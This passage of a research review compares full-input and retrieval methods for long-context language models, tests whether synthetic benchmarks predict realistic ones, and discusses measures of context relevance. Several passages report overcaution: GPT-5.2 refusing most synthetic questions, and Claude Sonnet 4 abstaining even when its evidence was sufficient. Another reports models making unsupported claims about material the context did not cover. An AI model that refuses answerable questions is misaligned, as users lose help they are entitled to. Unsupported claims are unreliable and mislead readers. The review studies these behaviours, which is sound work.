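- Agentic RAG lets the model write its own search queries, up to eight in a row, with three chunks returned each time. It can read about 12,000 tokens in all, or 5 percent of such a novel.
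- Full input gives the model the whole book. If the book doesn't fit in the context window, the answer counts as wrong.

Because of that last rule, full input averaged only 27.7 percent across all models and questions, compared with 48.1 for simple RAG and 55.8 for agentic RAG. When Du and colleagues counted only books that fit each model's window, full input scored highest at 62.4 percent, followed by agentic RAG at 58.0 and simple RAG at 51.5. The models with million-token windows could read every book, so their scores (in percent) cover all 1,124 questions.

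| Model | Simple RAG | Agentic RAG | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 43.5 | 52.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |

Full input beat the better kind of RAG by 14 to 19 points for every model here except GPT-4.1 mini. Padding therefore can't be the only reason that full input beats RAG on joined passages.

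The result is less uniform among models with smaller windows. Full input came first in only seven of the 14 model settings that have a full-input score on books that fit. OpenAI's o1 scored 51.7 percent with full input and 64.4 percent with agentic RAG. But 31 percent of o1's full-input responses didn't follow the required answer format, and the grader presumably marked them wrong. If they had been right as often as its other responses, o1 would have scored 75 percent. The same correction would put full input ahead in 13 of the 14 settings, though it favors full input because it doesn't adjust for RAG's own formatting errors. Failing to follow a format instruction after 150,000 tokens is still a weakness of full input, but it is a different problem from failing to understand the book.

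Simple RAG was also a weak baseline. Its scores all fell between 43.5 and 52.3 percent however capable the model was, which suggests that the three chunks often lacked the evidence. At least one model using agentic RAG solved 73 percent of the questions that no model could answer with simple RAG.

### Other natural documents

Not all results on natural documents favor full input. *LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared full input with RAG on 2,326 questions about novels, financial statements and sets of research papers linked by citations. With RAG, the models received five chunks of 600 tokens. Averaged over 11 models, full input led by 2.4 points on texts of about 32,000 tokens, and RAG led by 3.7 points at about 128,000.

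One weak model, Mistral Nemo 12B, accounts for nearly all of RAG's lead. It scored 15 percent when given the longer texts in full and 53 percent with RAG. Without Mistral Nemo, the average lead shrinks to 0.2 points. The three strongest models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 7 to 10 points higher with the full texts than with RAG.

The kind of question mattered more than the length. At 128,000 tokens, full input led by an average of 14 points on questions that compare parts of a text, while RAG led by 22 on questions whose answer was not in the text. A model given only five chunks often lacks the evidence to answer and has reason to decline, which is the correct response to every question of the second type. A benchmark's mix of questions can therefore determine which method scores higher. *LaRA* also found a smaller gap between the methods on novels than on papers and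 financial statements, whereas in Li and colleagues' January 2025 comparison, full input led clearly on stories and nearly tied with RAG on papers. The LaRA team considers the papers in QASPER unsuitable for the comparison because they are only about 5,000 tokens long, so the retrieved chunks can add up to nearly as much text as the paper itself.

The amount of text that RAG retrieves can also reverse a result. In the 2024 Google DeepMind comparison, GPT-4o scored 76 percent on ∞Bench's 229 multiple-choice questions about novels with full input and 41 percent with RAG, which supplied five 300-word chunks. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) gave a later version of GPT-4o 30,000 tokens of retrieved text, with the chunks in the order of the book, and it scored 93.1 percent. It scored 87.8 percent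 when the chunks were ordered by similarity to the question.

Full input had its own disadvantage in that 2024 result, because many of the novels exceeded GPT-4o's window and lost part of their text. LaRA showed how much this can matter by splitting the overlong novels into parts, asking a small Qwen model about each part and taking a vote, which raised the model's score from 68 to 88 percent. On the much shorter QuALITY texts, which fit easily, Laitenberger and colleagues found that full input scored 91.2 percent and beat every kind of RAG they tested.

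They also found that plain chunks consistently did better than RAPTOR when both supplied the same amount of text, whereas Li and colleagues ranked RAPTOR higher. RAG might therefore have come closer to full input in the 13,628-question comparison if it had used a different search system. Such choices probably explain part of the disagreement in the field. For example, *GSM-∞*, another 2025 paper, reports that RAG equals or beats full input on most existing long-context benchmarks.

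*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small GPT-5.4 models on 162 safety questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. The full input joined all three equipment manuals in the same order every time, rather than selecting documents for each question. The models averaged 73.1 percent correct with full input and 65.4 percent with RAG based on similarity of meaning. Full input's lead is about the same size as in Li and colleagues' study, though each full-input query cost 26 times as much as a RAG query.

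Models can also search the files themselves instead of relying on fixed retrieval of this sort. In Belcak and colleagues' experiment, models that did so matched or beat full input on nearly every benchmark. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on ∞Bench's novels, but without a full-input condition. On single books, a Qwen model that navigated the raw text did better than one using a conventional search system. With 20 novels in one collection, an agent running in OpenAI's Codex scored 0.26 out of 1 on open English questions by searching the raw files, and 0.46 with an index describing each part of each book. Each question concerned only one novel, which the agent had to find itself.

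## Do synthetic scores predict realistic ones?

A synthetic test is useful for choosing between models if it ranks them in the same order as a test on real documents would, even if it doesn't resemble those documents. Researchers check this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests order the models identically, about 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other.

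### Five models and three tests

In this invented example, five models answer questions about novels and take two synthetic tests. The easy needle test has 500 questions, so each question is worth 0.2 points.

| Model | Questions about novels | Hard synthetic test | Easy needle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 (1st) | 88 (2nd) | 99.4 (4th) |
| B | 65 (2nd) | 91 (1st) | 99.8 (2nd) |
| C | 58 (3rd) | 70 (3rd) | 99.6 (3rd) |
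| D | 44 (4th) | 52 (4th) | 100.0 (1st) |
| E | 31 (5th) | 33 (5th) | 99.0 (5th) |

Spearman's rank correlation, the usual measure, depends on *d*, the difference between a model's ranks on two tests, and *n*, the number of models:

- ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))
- Novels and hard test: d² sums to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9
- Novels and easy test: d² sums to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.1

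The easy test is saturated: nearly every model scores close to 100 percent, so their ranking depends on luck on a few questions. If model A had answered three more questions correctly and model D three fewer, the correlation would have been 1. A test on which nearly every model scores zero has the same problem.

### HELMET's correlations

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with seven categories of task, includes the largest comparison of this kind. It reports rank correlations between synthetic and realistic tasks for 35 instruction-tuned models at 128,000 tokens. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8. The original needle test had a correlation of at most 0.8 with each kind of realistic task, and the average RULER score had a correlation below 0.85 with each.

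Saturation explains much of this, because most models scored either 100 percent or close to zero on the original needle test. Of the seven models whose needle scores HELMET lists, five scored 100 percent at 128,000 tokens. The same five scored between 47 and 70 on questions to be answered from retrieved passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro found only 36 percent of the needles but had the best score on those questions, at 71. RULER's harder needle tasks, which surround the target with distractor needles, produced a wider range of scores and better predicted scores on realistic tasks.

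Questions over retrieved passages were the best proxy. HotpotQA scores, for example, had an almost linear relationship with scores on ∞Bench's questions about novels. Yen and colleagues attribute this to the distractors, which a search system chose for their relevance to the question. These make the context more confusing than unrelated essays would, and the task harder to saturate.

HELMET also publishes category scores for 22 models, which allow a rough check. At 128,000 tokens, the rank correlation with scores on long-document questions works out to 0.86 for tasks with retrieved passages and 0.55 for synthetic recall, even though HELMET chose its recall tasks because they correlated well with applications. Much of the gap comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 95 on recall and 13 on long documents. Without it, the correlations are 0.85 and 0.71.

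HELMET classes these passage questions as realistic, but their contexts are 100-word pieces of Wikipedia joined together, which would count as synthetic under Li and colleagues' January 2025 division. The finding that "synthetic tasks" predict realistic scores poorly therefore applies to needle tests and similar exercises, but not to joined passages with good distractors, which predicted them well.

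The analysis used old models, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the strongest, and nobody has repeated it with the leading models of late 2026. The simple needle test was already useless for ranking good models in 2024, so it is very unlikely to rank newer ones any better.

### Two synthetic tests with better claims

Yang and colleagues report that, across 12 models at 128,000 tokens, scores on LongBioBench, their benchmark of invented biographies, had a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET scores, compared with 0.559 for RULER scores.

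With only 12 models, both figures are imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about 0.55 to 0.96 for LongBioBench and −0.02 to 0.86 for RULER. The comparison is somewhat firmer than these ranges suggest, because both figures come from the same models. LongBioBench's figure also doesn't contradict HELMET's ceiling of 0.8. HELMET averaged correlations with separate tasks, while LongBioBench used a combined score, which is less noisy and so easier to predict. HELMET's overall average also includes its synthetic recall tasks, so if LongBioBench used that average, part of its standard for realistic performance was synthetic.

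*SYNC* (Cao, Zou and Wang, 2025) is designed to test more than retrieval. One context describes a network of numbered nodes, with a sentence for each connection, and is padded with many repeated statements that no node connects to itself. The tasks are to list the nodes connected to a given one (retrieval), find the shortest path between two nodes (tracking) and find the longest path in the network (global understanding). The other context consists of dictionaries between invented languages, with a similar progression of tasks. Within each domain, all three tasks use the same text, so a difference in score between tasks can't come from the context.

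Cao and colleagues tested 14 models. The table shows each test's rank correlation with a set of realistic tasks, averaged over contexts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The averages exclude the global tasks and the 128,000-token contexts, where most models scored near zero.

| Test | Average correlation with realistic tasks |
|---|---|
| Shortest path | 0.57 |
| Connected nodes | 0.56 |
| Translation through one dictionary | 0.56 |
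| RULER needle test with several values | 0.56 |
| Translation through several dictionaries | 0.52 |
| Looking up keys in a data file | 0.48 |
| *Other realistic tasks* | 0.51 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that a shortest-path task can be a good predictor of real-world performance, and suggest that real tasks may rely on tracking. The evidence for this is thin. The shortest-path task is a better predictor than a needle test by only 0.01, and the other tracking task, translation through several dictionaries, is a worse predictor than its retrieval version.

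The last row matters more, because it shows that realistic tasks predicted one another no better than most of the synthetic tasks predicted them. Some of HELMET's categories also correlated weakly with the others, particularly citing sources and learning from examples. There may be no single "realistic performance" for a synthetic test to predict. If so, even an excellent test would have a modest average correlation with realistic tasks.

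The three studies also use overlapping standards that are not purely realistic:

| Study | Models | Context length | What counts as realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELMET | 35 | 128,000 | Novels, scripts and legal documents, but also joined Wikipedia passages, search results and long lists of labeled examples |
| LongBioBench | 12 | 128,000 | HELMET |
| SYNC | 14 | 32,000 and 64,000 | Several HELMET tasks, including joined passages from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, plus parts of LongBench v2 |

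A synthetic test can rate well as a predictor partly because it predicts results on other assembled contexts. A stricter standard would compare it only with tests on whole works, such as the novels in NoCha.

### One kind of question, two kinds of text

In most of these comparisons, the synthetic and realistic tests differ in task as well as text. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) keeps the task similar. In both its synthetic and realistic halves, a model must pick out many small items, classify them and combine the results.

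The synthetic half joins short texts, such as spam messages, news headlines and app reviews, from existing classification datasets and gives each text a date and a user number. The model might have to say which category is most common, or whether a category became more frequent after a certain date. Numerical answers can get partial credit, with 0.75 points for a count that is off by one, 0.56 for a count that is off by two, and so on.

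The realistic half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. The questions are about dice rolls and spells, and fans of the show had already compiled the answers by hand. When three models from 2025 and 2026 were given only the episode numbers, none got more than 6 of 100 questions right in any run, so memory doesn't seem to help.

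The table gives scores out of 100 for eight of the 20 models. The realistic lengths correspond to one and three episodes.

| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | Synthetic, 64,000 | Synthetic, 128,000 | Realistic, 55,000 | Realistic, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.1 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 49.9 | 23.9 |
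| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 36.6 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 35.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.7 | 7.2 |

Across all 20 models, the rank correlation between the synthetic scores at 64,000 tokens and the realistic scores at 55,000 is 0.75. That is fairly high, but DeepSeek-R1 ranks 19th on the synthetic half and 8th on the realistic half, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks 9th and 2nd. Among the ten best models on the realistic half, the correlation is only 0.64. A correlation that includes very weak models can therefore overstate how well a test separates strong ones, which is usually what a buyer needs it to do.

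Bertsch and colleagues trace most of the large shifts to how models manage their reasoning. Nearly every line of a synthetic context is relevant, and DeepSeek-R1 apparently tried to label each item before deciding which ones mattered. In a sample of its responses, 56 percent never reached an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro hit its output limit on 64 percent of synthetic questions at 256,000 tokens, but did not on the transcripts. The correlation rises to 0.87 across the other 18 models when DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 4B Thinking, which had the same problem, are excluded.

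GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on the synthetic questions at 256,000 tokens because it refused to answer most of them. It attempted 32 percent and got 53 percent of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83 percent and got 45 percent of those right. By these figures, GPT-5.2 solved about 17 percent of all the questions and GPT-5 about 37 percent. A developer who saw only these totals could not tell that the newer model was more accurate when it answered.

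### When a test can't tell methods apart

Researchers also use synthetic tests to compare ways of building a model. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, changed how a model encodes the position of each token. They trained three versions of Llama 3 8B on contexts of 64,000 tokens: one with the standard encoding, one that cut off its lowest frequencies abruptly, and one, CoPE, that faded them out gradually. These are the scores at 64,000 tokens:

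| Test | Standard | Abrupt cut | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER needle test | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| HELMET, retrieved passages | 62.8 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| HELMET, questions about long documents | 7.7 | 10.3 | 15.1 |
| HELMET, summaries | 11.1 | 6.9 | 30.9 |

Needle tests up to the training length show no useful difference between versions that are 24 points apart on summaries. A difference does appear at 256,000 tokens, where CoPE found 78.5 percent of the needles and the other two versions found about 60 percent.

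The retrieved passages were little better as predictors, with only 0.4 points between CoPE and the standard version. At 128,000 tokens, the abrupt cut even scored highest on them, with 62.1 to CoPE's 56.8, although CoPE scored about twice as high on long documents. These results count against using joined passages as a general proxy, which HELMET recommends for quick development. But they come from three versions of one small model, which is much weaker evidence than HELMET's 35 models.

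The team also criticizes a lookup task from ∞Bench on which all three versions scored almost the same: 6.2 percent at 8,000 tokens, 12.8 at 16,000 and about 25 at 32,000. These scores are close to one sixteenth, one eighth and one quarter, as one would expect if the original contexts were about 128,000 tokens long, the test cut them to fit, and each version found the answer whenever it remained in the text. If so, the task was saturated despite the low scores, and most of its contexts were insufficient to answer the question.

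### Hard without being realistic

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) shows that synthetic tests needn't be too easy, even though some are saturated. In one task, the context is about 26,000 random strings of letters, and the model has to find the one place where five strings in a row are in alphabetical order, which a short computer program could do instantly.

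The harder versions add eight decoys, each a run of five strings with two neighboring strings swapped. Some versions scatter the decoys through the context, and others cluster them near the answer. Another set of tests uses words from the real documents in LongBench v2 and has longer runs. The table gives the percentage correct with the models' reasoning set to high.

| Words | Decoys | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
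|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | None | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings | Scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings | Clustered | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Real documents | None | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real documents | Scattered | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Real documents | Clustered | 93 | 68 | 56 |

With random strings, moving the decoys lowered Opus 4.6's score from 98 percent to 1 percent without lengthening the context. Difficulty here depends on how much careful checking the model has to do across the text, not on realism. Even in the versions built from real documents, the words' meanings are irrelevant to the task, so the documents are filler, like the novels in BABILong.

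The scores also reflect a limit of 16,000 tokens on each response, including reasoning. Jain and Velingker find that models failed mainly because they ran out of tokens. When the limit was raised to 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the version without decoys rose from 62 to 92 percent. The score then fell to 10 percent when the context was filled with 60,000 shorter strings, which took up the same number of tokens.

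When decoys are scattered among random strings, all three models score between 0 and 2 percent, so the test can't rank them any better than a saturated test could. In settings where the test does separate models, nobody has checked whether it ranks them in the same order as questions about real documents do.

### What carries over from synthetic training

Another way to test how much synthetic and realistic text have in common is to train a model on synthetic contexts and see whether it improves on a realistic task. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) used several grades of synthetic data to train two small models to handle 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000.

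They varied two features, which made four kinds of data. The evidence either had real names and natural wording or was simpler, with four-character codes for names or plainer sentences. The surrounding text was either varied or repeated a few sentences about grass and sky. A fifth kind of data had only lists and lookup tables, with no natural language. The table shows how Llama 3 8B then scored on three target tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. MDQA has one gold paragraph among retrieved ones, the MuSiQue questions need three steps, and the SummHay task is to identify the two documents that support a statement.

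| Training data | MDQA | MuSiQue | SummHay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evidence, varied surroundings | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Natural evidence, repeated filler | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Simplified evidence, varied surroundings | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Simplified evidence, repeated filler | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Symbols only | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| The target task's own data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
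| No extra training | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

No synthetic recipe was best on every task. The best synthetic data combined simplified evidence with varied surroundings on MDQA and SummHay, but natural evidence with repeated filler on MuSiQue. On MDQA, training on the most natural-looking data left the model worse than no extra training. The target task's own data gave the best result in every column here, but for the other model, Mistral 7B, the best synthetic data slightly beat it on MuSiQue, by 0.23 to 0.20.

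To explain these differences, Zhao and colleagues examined the models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model uses as it writes the next one. A head counts as a retrieval head if, while the model writes a word of the answer, the head attends most strongly to the same word in the context. Its score is the share of the answer it retrieves this way, averaged over many questions.

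On MuSiQue, training on the task's own data produced 129 retrieval heads in Llama. The best synthetic data produced 112 and the symbolic data 74, and most of these were also among the 129. Across the training sets, models usually did better on the task when their pattern of head scores was closer to that of the model trained on the task's own data.

Training on symbolic data evidently involved useful heads but didn't teach the model to use them well. The team copied the internal signals at the shared heads from the model trained on MDQA's own data into the model trained on symbols, which raised the second model's MDQA score from 0.48 to 0.73. The gains were largest for the weakest training data, and copying sometimes made performance worse.

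The overlap also depended on the task. In Llama, the head patterns for MDQA had a similarity of 0.84 out of 1 with those for MuSiQue, but only 0.15 with those for locating the supporting text in SummHay. That may be one reason a score on one long-context task is often a poor predictor of the score on another. The study's "real" data is also a limited standard for realism, because MDQA consists of joined Wikipedia paragraphs and the team lengthened MuSiQue with the sentences about grass and sky. The study explains how training on artificial contexts carries over to less artificial ones, but it includes no novels or other single long works.

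## Can context relevance be measured directly?

The labels "realistic" and "synthetic" describe where a text came from. A benchmark's builder can apply them without looking at the questions, so they can't indicate how much of the text a question requires. Measuring that requires examining the question and the text together, and usually a model's answers as well.

### Three simple measures

These formulas are only illustrations of what such a measurement might involve:

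- evidence share = gold tokens / all tokens in the context
- need for the context = accuracy with the context − accuracy without it
- need for one passage = accuracy with the whole context − accuracy with that passage removed

The first is scope in Qin and colleagues' formulas, and the second is the gain over the no-context test. Only the third scores individual passages, and it fails when two passages contain the same answer.

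Suppose the question is when the Tolmere library opened, and the context has three passages of equal length:

- P: "Paul Henning designed the Tolmere library, which opened in 1908."
- Q: "The people of Tolmere have borrowed books from their library since it opened in 1908."
- R: "A fire destroyed the town hall of Tolmere in the winter of 1931."

A model answers correctly whenever it has P or Q, and never otherwise.

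| Text given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 100% |
| Q and R (P removed) | 100% |
| P and R (Q removed) | 100% |
| P and Q (R removed) | 100% |
| R only | 0% |
| Nothing | 0% |

The need for the context is 100 points, but the need for each passage is zero. The third formula therefore gives P and Q the same score as the passage about the town hall fire, although the question can't be answered without one of them. Evidence share depends on how the passages are labeled. It is 67 percent if the dataset marks both P and Q as gold, and 33 percent if it marks only one, as QASPER's rules would require.

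When a model needs two passages together, the third formula instead gives too high a total. In the earlier question about the painter Ines Varga, removing either the passage on her native town or the one on the architect lowers accuracy to zero. Each passage therefore gets 100 points, and their total is twice the need for the whole context.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the total gain in accuracy among the passages. It considers every order in which the passages could be added and averages the rise in accuracy when each one is added. In the Tolmere item, whichever of P and Q is added first gets all the credit, so each averages 50 points and R gets none. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, since the 20 paragraphs of a MuSiQue context form more than a million combinations, but a sample of the orders gives an estimate. The Shapley value also gives 50 points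 each to two passages that a model needs together. Telling the two cases apart still requires removing a single passage, which leaves accuracy unchanged if either passage is enough and eliminates the gain if the model needs both.

Real search results can be just as redundant. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models answered questions using contexts of five gold passages. When closely related passages without the answer replaced two of the five, accuracy on the questions that the models attempted fell only from 56.9 to 54.9 percent. Unlike deleting a passage, replacing it doesn't shorten the context or move the later passages, but the replacement may itself be a distractor.

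*EviBench* (2026), a test of questions about products, handles redundancy by separating the smallest set of evidence that makes a question answerable from the larger set of sources a response may cite. In the Tolmere item, either P or Q alone is enough to answer the question, so each is a smallest set, and both are acceptable citations.

### Sufficient context

Joren and colleagues judge whether the context as a whole makes a plausible answer possible, rather than rating individual passages. Their definition doesn't require a reference answer, so a working RAG system could apply it to a question nobody has answered yet.

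Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, judged 115 items and matched the human labels on 107 of them (93 percent). Simply checking whether the reference answer appears in the text was right 81 percent of the time.

The judge labeled 55.4 percent of the MuSiQue contexts insufficient, which is hard to explain because the sample came from the answerable version of the dataset, whose contexts include all the gold passages. Cutting the contexts at 6,000 tokens doesn't explain it, since a limit of 10,000 gave almost the same result. The gold passages may often leave a connecting fact unstated, or the judge may be too strict. Its 93 percent accuracy comes from a test on 115 items from four other datasets, so that figure may not apply to MuSiQue.

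Joren and colleagues then compared how models behave with sufficient and insufficient contexts. Models from 2024 often gave wrong answers when they should have abstained. Supplying documents also made them abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without documents and 52 percent with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 18.6 percent. Some of that drop is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer.

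The models answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time even when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to information the models had learned in training, and some to lucky guesses and errors by the judge. In other cases, the context supplied part of the missing information. One question is which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model that learned the role in training can use the list to complete the answer. An insufficient context can therefore be relevant, and even necessary. *CLADE* (2026) also notes that the two-way label counts a passage as insufficient if it narrows down the answer without settling it.

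At least one newer model abstains more often when it has documents. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash correctly abstained on 3.7 percent of unanswerable questions without retrieval and 71.3 percent with a single search. *DeclineCraft* used different questions and a different measure from Joren and colleagues, so the results don't establish a trend. Models can also abstain too much. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on every task with contradictory evidence, but it was the most likely of the models tested to abstain when the evidence was sufficient.

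Instructions can change this behavior more than the context does. For *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote 30 cases in which a question has three parts and the reference material covers one, two or all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71 percent of the uncovered parts. Adding one sentence that told it to answer only from the material and to say when something was missing reduced the rate to zero. With a stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rates were 85 and 2 percent. The test is small and one person wrote all the cases, but the size of the effect suggests that benchmark developers should publish their instructions along with the scores. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a model filled gaps because it wasn't told not to or because it couldn't recognize them.

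### Evidence recall

Evaluators of RAG systems have long used a simpler score, evidence recall, which measures how much of the labeled evidence reaches the model:

- evidence recall = gold passages retrieved / all gold passages

If a question has eight gold passages and the search finds six, evidence recall is 75 percent. The score is easy to calculate and doesn't require a model to answer the question. However, it isn't affected by what else the search returns, so a system can reach 100 percent by returning the entire document. It also counts every gold passage equally and depends on the labels being right. In the Tolmere item, a search that finds P but misses Q gets 50 percent recall, even though the model has all it needs.

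Data from *HMARS* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) show how loosely recall and accuracy can be related. The HMARS system divides a long document among small models, which select pages for GPT-5.1 to read. The accuracy figures below combine the paper's results for five types of question.

| What GPT-5.1 read | Evidence recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 chunks of about 1,000 tokens | 33.1% | 63.1% |
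| 5 chunks of about 4,000 tokens | 57.1% | 49.7% |
| 20 chunks of about 1,000 tokens | 57.2% | 76.4% |
| Pages selected by HMARS | 99.4% | 79.5% |
| The whole document | presumably 100% | 68.7% |

Five large chunks and 20 small ones contained about the same amount of text and the same share of the evidence, yet accuracy differed by 27 points. Accuracy was lower with the whole document, which contained all the evidence, than with the 20 small chunks. Raising recall from 57 to 99 percent increased accuracy by only three points.

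Another common score, faithfulness, measures how many statements in a response the context supports. It is a poor substitute for a relevance score because it rates the response rather than the context. Mohammadi tried the version in RAGAS, a popular evaluation toolkit, on 20 responses he had checked by hand. It marked down all 20, including five he considered faultless, partly because it counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

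### Questions that need several passages

The questions behind the HMARS table come from a benchmark that tries to guarantee need through a filter. The team built it in four steps:

1. They took 29 English documents of 20,000 to 120,000 tokens from LongBench v2.
2. GPT-5.1 wrote 10 to 15 questions about each document, with an answer and the smallest set of passages that supported it.
3. They divided the documents into chunks of 1,024 tokens and kept only questions with at least four supporting chunks.
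4. For a question with, say, eight supporting chunks, they retrieved the eight chunks closest to it in meaning, and kept the question only if these included no more than half of the supporting ones.

The 195 remaining questions have an average of 8.6 supporting chunks, or about 8,800 tokens. That would be 7 percent of the longest documents and 44 percent of the shortest, far more than the roughly one percent in many of the items described earlier. But a whole chunk counts as evidence even if only one sentence in it matters.

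The filter's fourth step tests whether a search system finds the passages, but a passage can be hard to find without being necessary. This step may also favor questions with labeling errors. If GPT-5.1 lists an irrelevant passage, the search will probably miss it, which lowers recall and makes the question more likely to pass. The paper's example question has only three supporting chunks, one fewer than the rule requires.

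The filter doesn't test whether a model can still answer a question after a passage is deleted, but the table gives a rough substitute for that test. With 10 small chunks, average recall was 33.1 percent, so the model had all the labeled evidence for at most 33.1 percent of the questions. It answered 63.1 percent correctly, so for at least 30 percent of the questions it gave a correct answer without some of the supposedly necessary evidence. GPT-5.1 may have known some answers already, other passages may have repeated the evidence, or the grader may have accepted incomplete answers. In any of these cases, "at least four supporting chunks" doesn't mean that a model needs all of them.

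*Leave No Document Behind* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Loong, a benchmark of 1,600 questions about financial reports, legal cases and academic papers, with an average of 11 documents each. The paper states that every document in a test case is relevant to the answer and that ignoring any of them will make the answer fail. For example, one question asks for the cash holdings of every company supplied, in ascending order, so removing any company's report changes the correct answer.

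The claim doesn't hold for the whole benchmark. In 250 of the questions, one document contains all the evidence, and the team describes the others as noise. Another 143 ask for an extreme, such as the company with the highest total non-current assets. The answer in that example is Blue Dolphin Energy, and removing any other company's report wouldn't change it. A further 70 ask which or how many companies fall within a certain range, so reports from companies outside it don't affect the answer. These three types make up 29 percent of the benchmark.

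The questions about extreme values also show a weakness in deleting context to judge whether it is needed. A model that never saw the other reports could still name Blue Dolphin, but it would have no grounds for saying that nobody had more. It needs the other reports to justify the answer, but an accuracy score only shows whether it needs them to produce the answer.

Loong's test of RAG comes close to removing documents one at a time. When GPT-4o received only five chunks, which presumably came from at most five documents, it still earned full marks on 14 to 17 percent of the comparison questions, against 28 percent with full input. Some of those questions may have had five documents or fewer. On the clustering questions, where the model has to sort the documents into groups, full marks fell from 9 to 3 percent. Leaving out text clearly lowers scores on Loong, but not every omission makes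 the answer fail.

MuSiQue is built from short passages, but it has a better removal test than either, because it ensures that no remaining paragraph in its unanswerable questions contains the missing answer. This prevents a second copy from hiding the effect of a deletion, which happens in the Tolmere item.

### Does one part of a document depend on another?

Relevance can also be studied without a question to answer. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing long documents for training. In one method, a language model, Gemma 4, read two separate fragments of a document and judged whether someone who had read only the later one would fail to understand it because they were missing something specific from the earlier one.

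The judge's instructions list five kinds of dependence. The later fragment may use a name or term introduced in the earlier one, answer a question from it, reuse a value set in it, continue a sequence of events, or respond to an earlier claim. For example, if one fragment defines "M" as the name of a model and a later one reports that M reached 90 percent on a test, the second depends on the first. Sharing a topic is not enough, so two parallel encyclopedia entries do not depend on each other even if they use the same terms. A document's score is the share of its sampled pairs that the judge considers dependent.

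This describes well what joined passages lack, but dependence within a text is different from relevance to a question. Entries on two mountains are independent of each other, yet a reader needs both to say which is higher. In a novel, a scene in which a woman returns a ring may make no sense without the chapter in which she received it, but that chapter is irrelevant to a question about the weather in the scene. A text with many internal connections allows questions that need many parts of it, but a benchmark has to include such questions.

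Jia and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the 5 percent of documents that the judge rated highest. The model scored 50.2 on HELMET, compared with 51.1 after training on random long documents, a gap not much larger than the variation between training runs. They don't report comparing the judge's ratings with human ratings, so the judge may have been inaccurate, or it may have correctly identified a property that doesn't help training.

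A statistical measure worked better. It compares how well a model predicts each token from a long stretch of preceding text and from only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts if the longer text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable and raises its probability above about 14 percent. Training on documents where more than 5 percent of tokens counted raised the HELMET score to 55.6. The gains were mainly in retrieval, while scores on questions about long documents changed by at most 1.1 points. A measure that detects long-range connections may therefore be of little use for finding documents that help a model learn to answer questions about a whole work.

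### The extent depends on the question

In their January 2025 comparison, Li and colleagues describe the remaining problem as judging how well a context includes enough relevant content without unnecessary text. They think the right scope for a context depends on the question and is hard to define. The measures above make this point more specific, because each works only after someone has decided several things besides the text.

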